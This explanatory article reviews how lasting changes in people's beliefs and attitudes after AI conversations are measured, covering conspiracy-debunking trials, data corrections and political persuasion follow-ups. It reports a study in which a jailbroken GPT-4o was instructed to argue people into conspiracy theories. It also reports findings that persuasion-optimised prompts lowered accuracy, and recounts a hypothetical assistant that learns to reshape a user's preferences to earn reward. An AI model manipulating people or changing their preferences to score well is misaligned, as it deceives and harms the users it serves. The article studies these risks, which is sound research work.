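# Measuring lasting changes in people's beliefs and preferences caused by using AI

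## What counts as a lasting change caused by AI

Researchers study whether talking or writing with AI systems changes people's views, and how much of the change remains weeks or months later. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. In the usual experiment, a participant rates how strongly they hold a view, talks with the chatbot for a few minutes, rates the view again, and rates it once more after a delay.

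Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, ran such an experiment on popular misconceptions about psychology, including the claim that people use only 10% of their brain's potential. Their 375 participants rated sixteen statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. One group then had a three-round exchange with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against that belief and address the participant's reasons for it. Among people in this group who completed every session, the average rating of the belief was 91 before the chat, 52 just after it, 50 after ten days, and 57 after two months.

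Her four ratings cannot show that the chatbot changed her mind, and whether most of the change lasted depends on how one counts it.

### Belief, attitude, preference and value

A belief is something a person takes to be true. Philosophers use the word in much the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), where a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Experimenters usually measure a belief by asking people to rate their confidence in a statement, as Corbett and Tangen did.

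An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with a policy or a moral statement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants reported how far they agreed with written opinions on British political issues.

A preference is what a person wants or would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as comparative, meaning that someone prefers one thing to another. People can state a preference or show it in what they do, and the two do not always match.

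A value is a more general standard of what matters, such as security, achievement or benevolence, that guides choices in many areas of life. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make values the most abstract of four layers, above momentary wants, practical goals and the commitments that make up a person's identity. They call all four layers preferences, though most experimenters use the word more narrowly.

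Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and values are only loosely linked, so one can change without the others. For example, a voter may come to believe that a carbon tax would cut emissions but keep her negative attitude towards it because she worries about fuel prices. Another voter may come to support the tax but still prefer a larger car. A third may reverse his view of the tax without changing his values, because he has learned something about which policy serves them.

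There is some experimental evidence of this looseness. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) measured belief in a conspiracy theory separately from what participants intended to do about it. In their second study, a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by about 12 points more than a neutral chat did. It also raised participants' intention to ignore or unfollow accounts that promote the theory. Their intention to join a protest supporting it fell too, but by too little to distinguish from chance, perhaps because few had meant to protest anyway. These are the figures published in 2024, and the journal *Science* has since alerted readers to inconsistent screening and a faulty public dataset in an *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which Phelan summarised. The researchers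 report that their corrected results agree with the originals in direction, significance and substantive size, though the correction they posted in September 2026 covers protest intentions in only one of the second study's two survey waves.

A change in one belief may not spread even to related beliefs. Corbett and Tangen found no reliable difference between their groups on the misconceptions the chatbot had not discussed.

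It therefore matters what a study measured, whatever its title suggests. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is based on participants' ratings of moral judgements, which are attitudes in the sense used here. Those ratings may change because participants' values have changed, or because participants have formed a new opinion about how an old value applies to the case.

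### The effect at a given time, and how much of it remains

Suppose that one group talks with the AI and a comparison group does something else, such as chatting about a neutral topic. Write A(t) for the mean rating in the AI group at time t and C(t) for the mean rating in the comparison group at the same time. The effect at time t is the gap between them:

E(t) = A(t) − C(t)

Time zero is the moment just after the interaction, so E(0) is the immediate effect. Retention is the share of that effect which remains at a later time:

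R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

In an invented example, a chatbot argues for a policy, and afterwards mean support on a scale of 0 to 100 is 62 in the AI group and 50 in the comparison group. The immediate effect is 12 points. Two months later the means are 55 and 51, so the follow-up effect is 4 points. Retention is 4/12, or one third. If the AI lowers support instead, both effects are negative and the ratio is still positive.

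E(0) and E(t) must be measured in the same people. If E(0) includes everyone who took part and E(t) only those who came back, the ratio mixes the fading of the effect with a change in who is answering. The follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) meets this condition. The researchers asked 2,782 participants for their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a persuasive conversation. In those same conversations, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, a retention of 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so even if one treats the immediate effect as exact, retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

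Retention figures should also be reported with the delay before the follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.02, meaning no detectable loss, 14 days after an AI dialogue intended to make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three interventions, because the delays differ by a factor of about twenty and the outcomes are of different kinds.

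The ratio also doesn't show how much of the shift each person kept. If all participants initially shifted by the same amount, retention would be one third whether everyone kept a third of their shift or a third of them kept all of it and the rest returned to where they began. These outcomes are rather different for someone worried about manipulation, and only data on individual participants can distinguish them.

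### Why one person's before and after is not enough

In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, a chatbot tried to correct participants' misconceptions, and their average belief in them fell 34 points over two months, from 91 to 57. The correction shouldn't be credited with the whole drop, because belief also fell 14 points, from 89 to 75, in a group whose misconceptions nobody tried to correct. That group talked with the same model about cats and dogs, firefighters or the healthcare system.

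Several things could produce such a drift. People come across new information in two months, and a question about the brain may lead some of them to look up the answer. The researchers had also selected each person's highest rating, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. The way preferences are measured may also contribute. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference when asked for it, so the answer can change with the wording of the question or with whether people are asked to choose or to rate.

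A researcher can't measure the chatbot's effect on a single participant, because that would require both her rating two months after the corrective chat and her rating at the same point without it, and only one of those will exist. Random assignment instead lets researchers compare groups. If chance alone decides who gets the corrective chat, the groups differ beforehand only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure, such as stubbornness. These chance differences matter less as the groups grow, and researchers can use statistics to estimate the uncertainty that remains. News, second thoughts and the effects of answering the same question repeatedly then influence both groups alike, so the remaining gap between them, E(t), estimates the average effect of the AI conversation. If participants had chosen for themselves whether to talk to the debunking chatbot, those who already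 had doubts might have been the first to volunteer, and the gap would have reflected their doubts as well as the chatbot's arguments.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, put this in general terms. They define what an interaction leaves in a person as the difference between two paths, one with the interaction and one with a stated alternative, at a stated time. It follows that an effect can shrink from either side:

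E(t) − E(0) = [A(t) − A(0)] − [C(t) − C(0)]

They then reanalysed Corbett and Tangen's data with all 375 participants, adjusting for starting beliefs. The AI group's belief was 36.6 points below the neutral-chat group's just after the chat and 20.8 points below at two months, so 57% of the effect remained. Over that time, the neutral group's ratings fell by 9.8 points, which accounts for about 62% of the lost effect. The AI group's ratings rose by only 6.0 points, so the loss doesn't mean that people went almost halfway back to their old belief. The 62% figure assumes that data from people who dropped out are missing at random, given what the researchers knew about them. Other assumptions change the figure, but it stayed above half under most of those they tried.

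The choice of comparison group matters just as much. A third group read a textbook-style passage with accurate information on their misconception. The AI's advantage over that group was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 points at two months, so 84% of it remained, though this estimate is imprecise. The same conversations therefore show 57% retention when compared with no correction and 84% when compared with reading the passage.

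### Whether the view changed, whether it lasted, whether it improved

People often confuse the questions of whether a view changed, whether the change lasted and whether it was for the better. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

Many experiments measure only immediate change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the researchers measured beliefs only just after participants had talked with a potentially manipulative chatbot, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish lasting revision from temporary compliance. Even when a follow-up shows that a change lasted, the AI may not have caused it. One analysis in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) estimates how much of participants' immediate change in belief about the assassination of Charlie Kirk remained in a later survey, regardless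 of what had caused the change. The researchers note that this estimate is not a causal effect. Measuring the causal effect requires comparing the experiment's groups at follow-up.

E(t) and R(t) don't measure whether a change is for the better. Factual beliefs can at least be judged by their accuracy. Someone who stops believing that people use only 10% of their brains, for example, has become more accurate. But a change can also make people more accurate on some cases and less accurate on others. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students practised a diagnostic task, some of them with an AI that was right on most cases but systematically wrong on one type. When the students who had used the AI later worked without it, they made errors on 26% of the cases of that type, compared with 1% for students who had practised alone. They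 did slightly better than the other students on the remaining cases.

Improvement is harder to define for preferences and values than for beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a person who learns more about what she wants from a person whose wants themselves change, through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience. When the wants themselves change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so one cannot defend the change by citing what she would have wanted had she known more.

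Lasting changes in preferences also matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with people's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than holding her to the plan. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start. A system judged by how well it satisfies preferences can therefore score well by changing them. The score would not reveal the change, but measuring how Alice's preferences moved, relative to how they would have developed otherwise, might. The duration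 of the change would also matter, since a brief craving is less significant than a lasting change in how she lives.

The relevant studies differ in what they can establish. Randomised experiments with a single conversation and a later survey provide the best evidence on cause and durability together, though the conversation is brief and arranged by the researchers. Experiments with writing assistants test whether suggested wording can shift the opinions of people who only intended to write something. Trials that assign people to use an AI system for several weeks are closer to ordinary use and can detect effects that build up slowly, but more participants drop out. Records from deployed systems show what very large numbers of people actually do, but the users chose the system and their own topics, so a link between use and opinion may run in either direction. Formal models involve no participants.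 Researchers use them to work out which behaviour a given objective would reward if people's preferences responded to the system in a specified way, but experiments are needed to test whether real people respond that way.

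## Conversations that weaken or strengthen false beliefs

The best-known experiments that pair one AI conversation with a later survey concern conspiracy theories, which explain important events as the work of secret, malevolent plots. Psychologists have often regarded belief in such theories as hard to change. According to one influential account, these beliefs satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being unique, so contrary evidence should have little effect. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too generic. Two people may believe in the same plot for different reasons, and a leaflet that addresses one person's reasons may not address the other's. A language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

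In the 2024 experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model. In the first study, about 60% discussed their theory for three rounds with the model, which had been given their reasons and rating and argued against the theory. The others talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards participants rated the same sentence again.

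In the first study, belief fell by 21.4% of its starting level in the debunking group and by 1.0% in the neutral group. In the second study, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the estimated gap between the groups was 16.8 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points in the second. The often-quoted fall of about 20% is the proportional before-and-after change among people who had the debunking conversation, not the share of them who gave up their theory. In the first study, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought their theory more likely to be false than true, compared with 2.4% of the neutral group.

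The conversation had less effect on people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Among them, the gap was 5.8 points, and the interval (0.3 to 11.4) only just excludes zero.

The changes also appear to have been mostly toward the truth. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Among the 1.2% of participants who had named a plot that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, belief did not fall detectably, but the group was so small that the interval for the effect runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

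### Ten days and two months later

The researchers followed up only the first study. To enter its main analysis, participants had to name a genuine conspiracy theory, rate it at 50 or higher, and confirm that the model had summarised it accurately. The follow-up results therefore cover only people who already believed a theory, not those who were merely curious about one. After ten days 631 people answered again, and after two months 529 did.

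Costello and colleagues estimate that belief changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3, and describe the effect as "virtually undiminished". Their model estimates how belief moved after the conversation, so it does not directly give the share of the original effect that lasted. But if belief rose by 2.3 points, the unfavourable end of the interval, and all of that rise reduced the effect, about 86% of the original 16.8 points would remain. This is unusually durable, given that Corbett and Tangen's chatbot lost much of its advantage over a neutral chat, also over two months.

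Dropouts could have biased the two-month results. About 32% of participants had left by then, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups, and those who left the debunking group had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. These similarities make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because people who started with the same beliefs may have reacted differently to the conversation. For example, someone who later searched for the theory and decided that the chatbot had been wrong might be less inclined to answer another survey from the same researchers.

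Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned fully to their starting belief. The effect was still 12.7 points. However, 14% is close to the share of participants lost at ten days and well below the share lost at two months. Applying the same pessimistic assumption to a third of the sample would reduce an effect of 16.8 points to roughly 11, which is still a large change two months after an eight-minute conversation.

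### Errors in the data, and repetitions of the experiment

*Science*'s June 2026 expression of concern was about two faults, which Phelan describes. The screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the code that produced the results, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. A reader could have noticed a discrepancy in the accepted manuscript, where Costello and colleagues list 1,190 people who began the first study and exclusions that leave 753, but report analysing 774.

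According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers themselves reported the problems to the journal after learning that some of the published values were difficult to reproduce.

The corrected data followed in September 2026. With the screening rules applied consistently, the first study has 748 participants instead of 774 and the second has 1,346 instead of 1,553. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original abstract counted 2,190 believers. In the corrected record, Costello and colleagues again report that belief fell by about 20%, that the effect remained after two months, and that belief in conspiracies the conversation had not covered also weakened. They keep the original restrictions on who is included in the persistence analysis.

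The correction also concerns the standard errors. The manuscript describes robust ones, which allow for ratings that vary more in some groups than in others, but the original code calculated ordinary ones, which the correction keeps. This affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. The loss of 207 people from the second study, however, could change the estimates. The gaps of 16.8 and 12.3 points and the follow-up figures all predate the correction, so they are best treated as approximate.

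New experiments are a stronger check than any reanalysis because a merging error in one dataset can't affect another. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He gave no figures and did not mention a follow-up. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt, also found that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, though it covered only those about health.

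The original researchers have also repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. There is now good reason to trust the immediate effect, but the evidence that it lasts two months is much weaker because it comes mainly from the 529 people who answered the last survey in one study.

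### Does scepticism carry over to other theories?

Discussing the weaknesses of one conspiracy theory might make a person more skeptical of other theories. Costello and colleagues tested this in their first study by asking participants to rate their belief in fifteen well-known theories as well as their own. Average belief in the theories participants had not discussed fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the neutral group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level, but this is a before-and-after comparison without the neutral group.

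The researchers also compared the two groups on only the theories each participant had believed at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and by 3.3 in the neutral group. The fall after neutral chats, such as one about firefighters, probably reflects regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked out statements that each person rated highly. The difference between the groups, which removes this drift, was about 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points after two months (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.4). Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have lasted, although the first figure includes people who later dropped out.

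Later experiments tested whether scepticism would extend to events that had not yet happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied people recruited soon after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Very little was known about the gunman or his motives, so the model, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, had few facts to work with. The main results concern the 472 of 789 participants who held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. They either discussed their view with the model for at least five rounds, debated cats and dogs with it, or read a fact-checked list of fifteen pieces of information.

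The debunking conversation lowered participants' confidence in their own theory by 7.0 points more than the neutral chat did (d = 0.38, or 0.38 standard deviations of the starting ratings) and by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 believers after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and found similar gaps of 7.5 and 6.5 points. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports Cornell University's estimate that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The chatbot did work better, but the ratio is sensitive to small differences because it implies that the fact sheet moved people by only about one point. If it had moved them by two, the ratio would have roughly halved.

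Neither experiment can show how long these changes lasted, because the researchers waited for another event and asked about that instead of asking about the original theory again.

Two months after the Trump experiment, 270 of the earlier believers answered questions about a second gunman, who had hidden on Trump's property and been charged with attempted assassination. The odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people were 0.48 times as high among those who had been through the debunking conversation as among the rest (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.78). The result hardly changed when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended not to return.

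The first version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described these participants as half as likely to believe conspiracies about the new event. That overstates the result, because it treats odds as probabilities. If 60% of the comparison group had expected a cover-up, for example, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Halving the odds to 0.75 would lower the share to about 43%, which is a considerable drop but not a halving. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan for the Trump experiment in advance, so they had more freedom to choose which outcomes to analyse.

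The researchers did register a plan for the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, and its results are weaker. About a month after the original conversation, 872 of the believers answered questions about a mass shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. Conspiratorial beliefs about the attack were only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, though the interval around that estimate almost reached zero. After the researchers weighted the data to account for differences in who returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

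Another analysis in the same plan gave a more favourable result. People whose belief about Kirk's killing had fallen further during the first session tended to hold weaker conspiracy beliefs a month later. An estimated 12% of the original change appeared in their views of the church attack and 19% in their views of other popular theories. These percentages are not causal effects. They also measure how far a change spread to different beliefs, so they cannot be compared with figures for how much of a change in a single belief lasted.

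The carry-over from a debunking conversation seems real but small, at a few points on a 100-point scale. Of the attempts to detect it after a new event, one clearly succeeded and one narrowly failed.

### Which ingredients the effect needs

Debunking conversations with an AI are long, polite, tailored to the individual and full of facts, and the AI may seem impartial. Any of these features could explain the change in belief. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, researchers changed one feature of the standard conversation at a time, and each of 1,290 conspiracy believers took part in one version.

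| Version of the experiment | Mean fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement that participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
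| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, which removed evidence and reasoning, differed clearly from the standard one. It reduced the effect by about 7.2 points, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 2.8 to 11.4. But most of the altered versions had around 130 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. A friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality could still account for two or three points of the effect without producing a clear difference in the table.

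Two of the versions test whether the method of measurement produces some of the change. Writing out the evidence for a belief can make a person notice gaps in it, so this reflection might cause part of the fall. If so, it should matter whether people give their first rating before or after writing, but the order made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the neutral group also wrote out its evidence, and its belief fell by only 1.4 points. Deliberately reflecting on one's doubts might reduce belief more than listing reasons in favour of it does.

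The second experiment also tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some of its 903 participants received a single message from the AI, tailored to their theory and their reasons for believing it, with no chance to reply. The message lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the neutral chat did, making it about 79% as effective as the full conversation (credible interval 58% to 101%). Back-and-forth discussion may help a little, but a tailored page of text achieves most of the effect. The researchers suggest that humans might do about as well if they had comparable evidence, which few people have for every theory a believer might name.

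The effect also doesn't seem to require trust in AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also occurs when participants think the AI is human. Ballot and colleagues conclude that their chatbots succeeded despite seeming artificial. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points.

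The Trump experiment seems compatible with these findings, even though the model reduced belief when hardly any facts about the gunman were known. An analysis of the conversations in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that the model relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on the case for caution while so much was unknown. Pointing out that nobody has produced evidence of a plot is still a fairly good argument, and the least effective version in the table could use neither facts nor that kind of reasoning. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, a sheet of fifteen accurate facts did very little on its own. Facts seem to work when they address the person's actual reasons for the belief.

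None of this can explain why the change should last. Every comparison in the table uses the final ratings from *Just the Facts*, which participants gave immediately after the AI interaction. Costello and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024, based on a long-standing theory of persuasion that views people form by thinking carefully about arguments outlast those they form from superficial cues. If that is right, the 3.8-point change achieved without evidence should fade sooner than the 10.9-point change achieved with it. An experiment could check this by recontacting both groups, but it would need to be large, because the effect without evidence is so small that keeping all of it and keeping about half would differ by only a point or two at follow-up.

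### When the model argues for the conspiracy

The same abilities could also strengthen false beliefs. A model that can find the facts most relevant to a person's doubts can also find, or invent, evidence that seems to support a falsehood. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that lies might make more compelling arguments than the truth, and that models with fewer restrictions might therefore be more persuasive.

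*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Some conversations used a "jailbroken" version of the model, with its built-in safeguards disabled. The model was able to persuade people in both directions.

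These participants began near 50 on the scale, while most of those in the debunking studies began at around 80. A person who begins near 50 has room to move in either direction and is less invested in the answer. The results therefore concern how an AI might persuade undecided people. They don't show that it could strengthen a committed believer's belief or persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory to accept it.

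They also leave open how long such a belief would last, which is difficult to test ethically. The researchers had to give participants a corrective conversation afterwards, because scientists who deliberately plant a falsehood are responsible for removing it. Correcting it sooner reduces the chance that the person will act on it or pass it on. Debunking studies don't have this problem, because participants leave with a more accurate belief than they arrived with and can keep it for two months without ethical objection. To measure the durability of an induced false belief in the same way, researchers would have to send people home misinformed and wait, and the belief could do more harm the longer it lasted.

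A later survey can't solve this problem, because it would measure the combined effect of the persuasion and the correction. Suppose a group's average belief in a theory rises from 50 to 65 after the model argues for it, drops to 48 after the correction, and is 50 two months later. The correction has evidently lasted, but we can't tell from these figures whether the average would have been 64 or 52 by then without it. We would need to know that to judge the danger from a chatbot that misleads people outside a laboratory, where nobody arranges a correction.

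Researchers have some partial substitutes for leaving a false belief uncorrected. One is to compare corrected participants, weeks later, with people who never heard the argument for the theory. If the corrected group still believed the theory more, the persuasion would have had a lasting effect, which would probably have been larger without the correction. Another is to delay the correction by an hour or a day to measure the start of any decline. Extrapolating that decline over several months would be unreliable, however, because an effect may drop quickly and then level off. Researchers could also leave a harmless falsehood uncorrected for longer, such as an invented fact about an obscure animal. But almost nobody repeats or disputes such facts, whereas a person with a new suspicion about vaccines will meet many people eager to reinforce or challenge it.

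That difference in surroundings is also why the two-month result from the debunking studies can't be assumed to hold for false beliefs that a chatbot has instilled. People who have given up a conspiracy theory may go back to the friends and websites that convinced them of it, while people who have just acquired one may go back to surroundings where most of what they hear contradicts it. The new belief could then fade faster than a correction does. But people may instead search for more about it, find a community that shares their suspicion, and end up more convinced than the chatbot left them. Both outcomes are plausible, and the second would be much more worrying.

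When a chatbot changes someone's view on a contested policy, researchers can more easily justify leaving the new opinion in place and asking about it again months later. Someone who comes to favour a higher minimum wage after talking with a chatbot, for example, has not acquired a false belief, provided the arguments were accurate.

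## Political persuasion measured again months later

Researchers have asked people about their political opinions as long as ten months after an AI tried to change those opinions, but the AI's arguments in these experiments were not always accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims that AI systems had made while arguing about British politics. The language model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The instructions that made the strongest models most persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some of the lasting changes in opinion may therefore be based on false information.

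### One month after a conversation with GPT-4o

In each of the project's three experiments, adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position, explained their view in writing, and then talked with an AI instructed to persuade them of it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants in the first experiment had two conversations. The first was used to compare many language models on ten issues taken from opinion polls, and the second used GPT-4o on a much wider range of issues.

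The researchers surveyed participants again after a month. They estimated how much of the effect lasted only for GPT-4o, using people who had answered both just after the conversation and at the follow-up. 36% of the immediate effect remained for conversations on the ten issues, and 42% for those on the wider range. The similar results suggest that the choice of issues didn't matter much.

The remaining effect was probably about four points. GPT-4o's conversations in this experiment moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message did, which made them 41% more persuasive. That implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which roughly two fifths would have remained. This estimate is rough because the people who came back may have reacted differently from the whole sample.

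The follow-up took place before the researchers trained any models specifically to persuade. In the later experiments, a second model scored a dozen or more possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most convincing. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points. Nobody knows how much of that larger effect would have remained a month later.

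### Five to ten months later

The follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came much later than those in earlier studies of AI persuasion, which, according to the researchers, had stopped at two months. In three experiments, participants discussed one of ten positions on UK policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The humans included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion contest, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers, and the AIs included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

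In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone to rate the same positions again. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third. Participants in a fourth experiment, which measured donations to the charity Save the Children, received a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate some of it.

| Comparison | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
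|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes: AI against neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Attitudes: human persuaders against neutral chat | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| Attitudes: AI against human persuaders | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Donations: AI against canvassers | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence | −2.2 to 5.0 |

The figures for attitudes come from the 2,782 people who answered again, while the immediate figure for donations covers everyone in the fourth experiment.

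The AI had a small lasting effect on attitudes, estimated at 1.9 points, that was probably not due to chance. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, but its interval reaches 1.9 points, so it could have been as large as the AI estimate. Comparing the AI and human persuaders directly is more precise than comparing either with the neutral group, because the first two experiments had only 1,547 neutral conversations but 6,489 with an AI working at full speed.

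The AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%, but given the interval in the table, the human figure could be anything from below zero to 26%. This doesn't establish that AI changes attitudes more durably than people do, and the researchers claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share. They had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. In the first two experiments, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Participants may have had less chance to think of objections to the AI, and attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. The follow-up shows no sign of this, but it isn't precise enough to rule it out.

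The results suggest that fading slows down over time. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, as GPT-4o's did in the first month, about 1% would remain after five months and 0.01% after ten. The 14% that remained is far more than this. The two projects used different models and conversations, so their results can't be placed on a single curve, but a quick loss followed by a small, lasting remainder would fit them better than a decline at a constant rate. The conversations debunking conspiracy theories seem to have followed neither pattern, since they kept nearly all of their effect for two months.

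Many people did not return, however. Of the project's 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders, 2,888 took part in the donation experiment. So at least 4,035 took part in the attitude experiments, and at least 31% of those people did not answer again. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held when the researchers reweighted the data and when they calculated how far selective dropout could have changed the result.

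The gap between the AI and the neutral chat needs the same scrutiny, because its interval starts just above zero. If 31% of participants were missing and the conversation had no lasting effect on any of them, the average effect for everyone would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. The average would be zero only if the missing participants had moved about four points away from the position the AI argued for. That seems unlikely, though not impossible if the conversation irritated them. The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

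### Could participants have been trying to please the researchers?

The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as demand effects, in which participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. This is a good argument about the part of the effect that lasted, because to fake it, participants would have had to remember which side their chat partner took months earlier and still want to please the researchers. Most would have had to remember several sides, since they had held several conversations on different issues.

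The argument doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. These could reflect sincere opinions that faded, or polite answers that participants no longer felt a need to give, and a later survey cannot distinguish between the two.

Demand effects can make AI seem more persuasive than it is and make its real influence seem shorter-lived. Suppose that politeness accounted for 8 of the original 12.9 points and had worn off completely by the follow-up. The sincere effect would then have fallen from 4.9 points to 1.9, so 39% of it would have lasted instead of 14%. The follow-up is good evidence that the AI changed some attitudes for months, but it does not show that the whole immediate effect was real.

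### Voters' preferences between candidates

A short conversation may have less influence on voters choosing between candidates, because they have often heard a great deal about both. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two, focusing on either policy or personal qualities. There was no neutral chat for comparison, so the effect is the gap in ratings between people who heard the case for Trump and people who heard the case for Harris. The reported figures imply an immediate gap of between two and three points.

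Lin and colleagues asked participants the same questions again more than a month later. About 16% did not return, and the researchers found no sign that dropout depended on which candidate the AI had supported. In their main analysis, for each point a person's answers had changed just after the conversation, 0.34 points remained at follow-up (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). They conclude that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted, or about a quarter if everyone who dropped out returned to their original view.

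Like the analysis of beliefs about Charlie Kirk's killing, this one can include changes that the AI did not cause. Before the conversation, participants wrote about the issue or quality that mattered most to them, and some may have begun to change their minds while writing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but they consider such changes very unlikely because the ratings were only about eight minutes apart.

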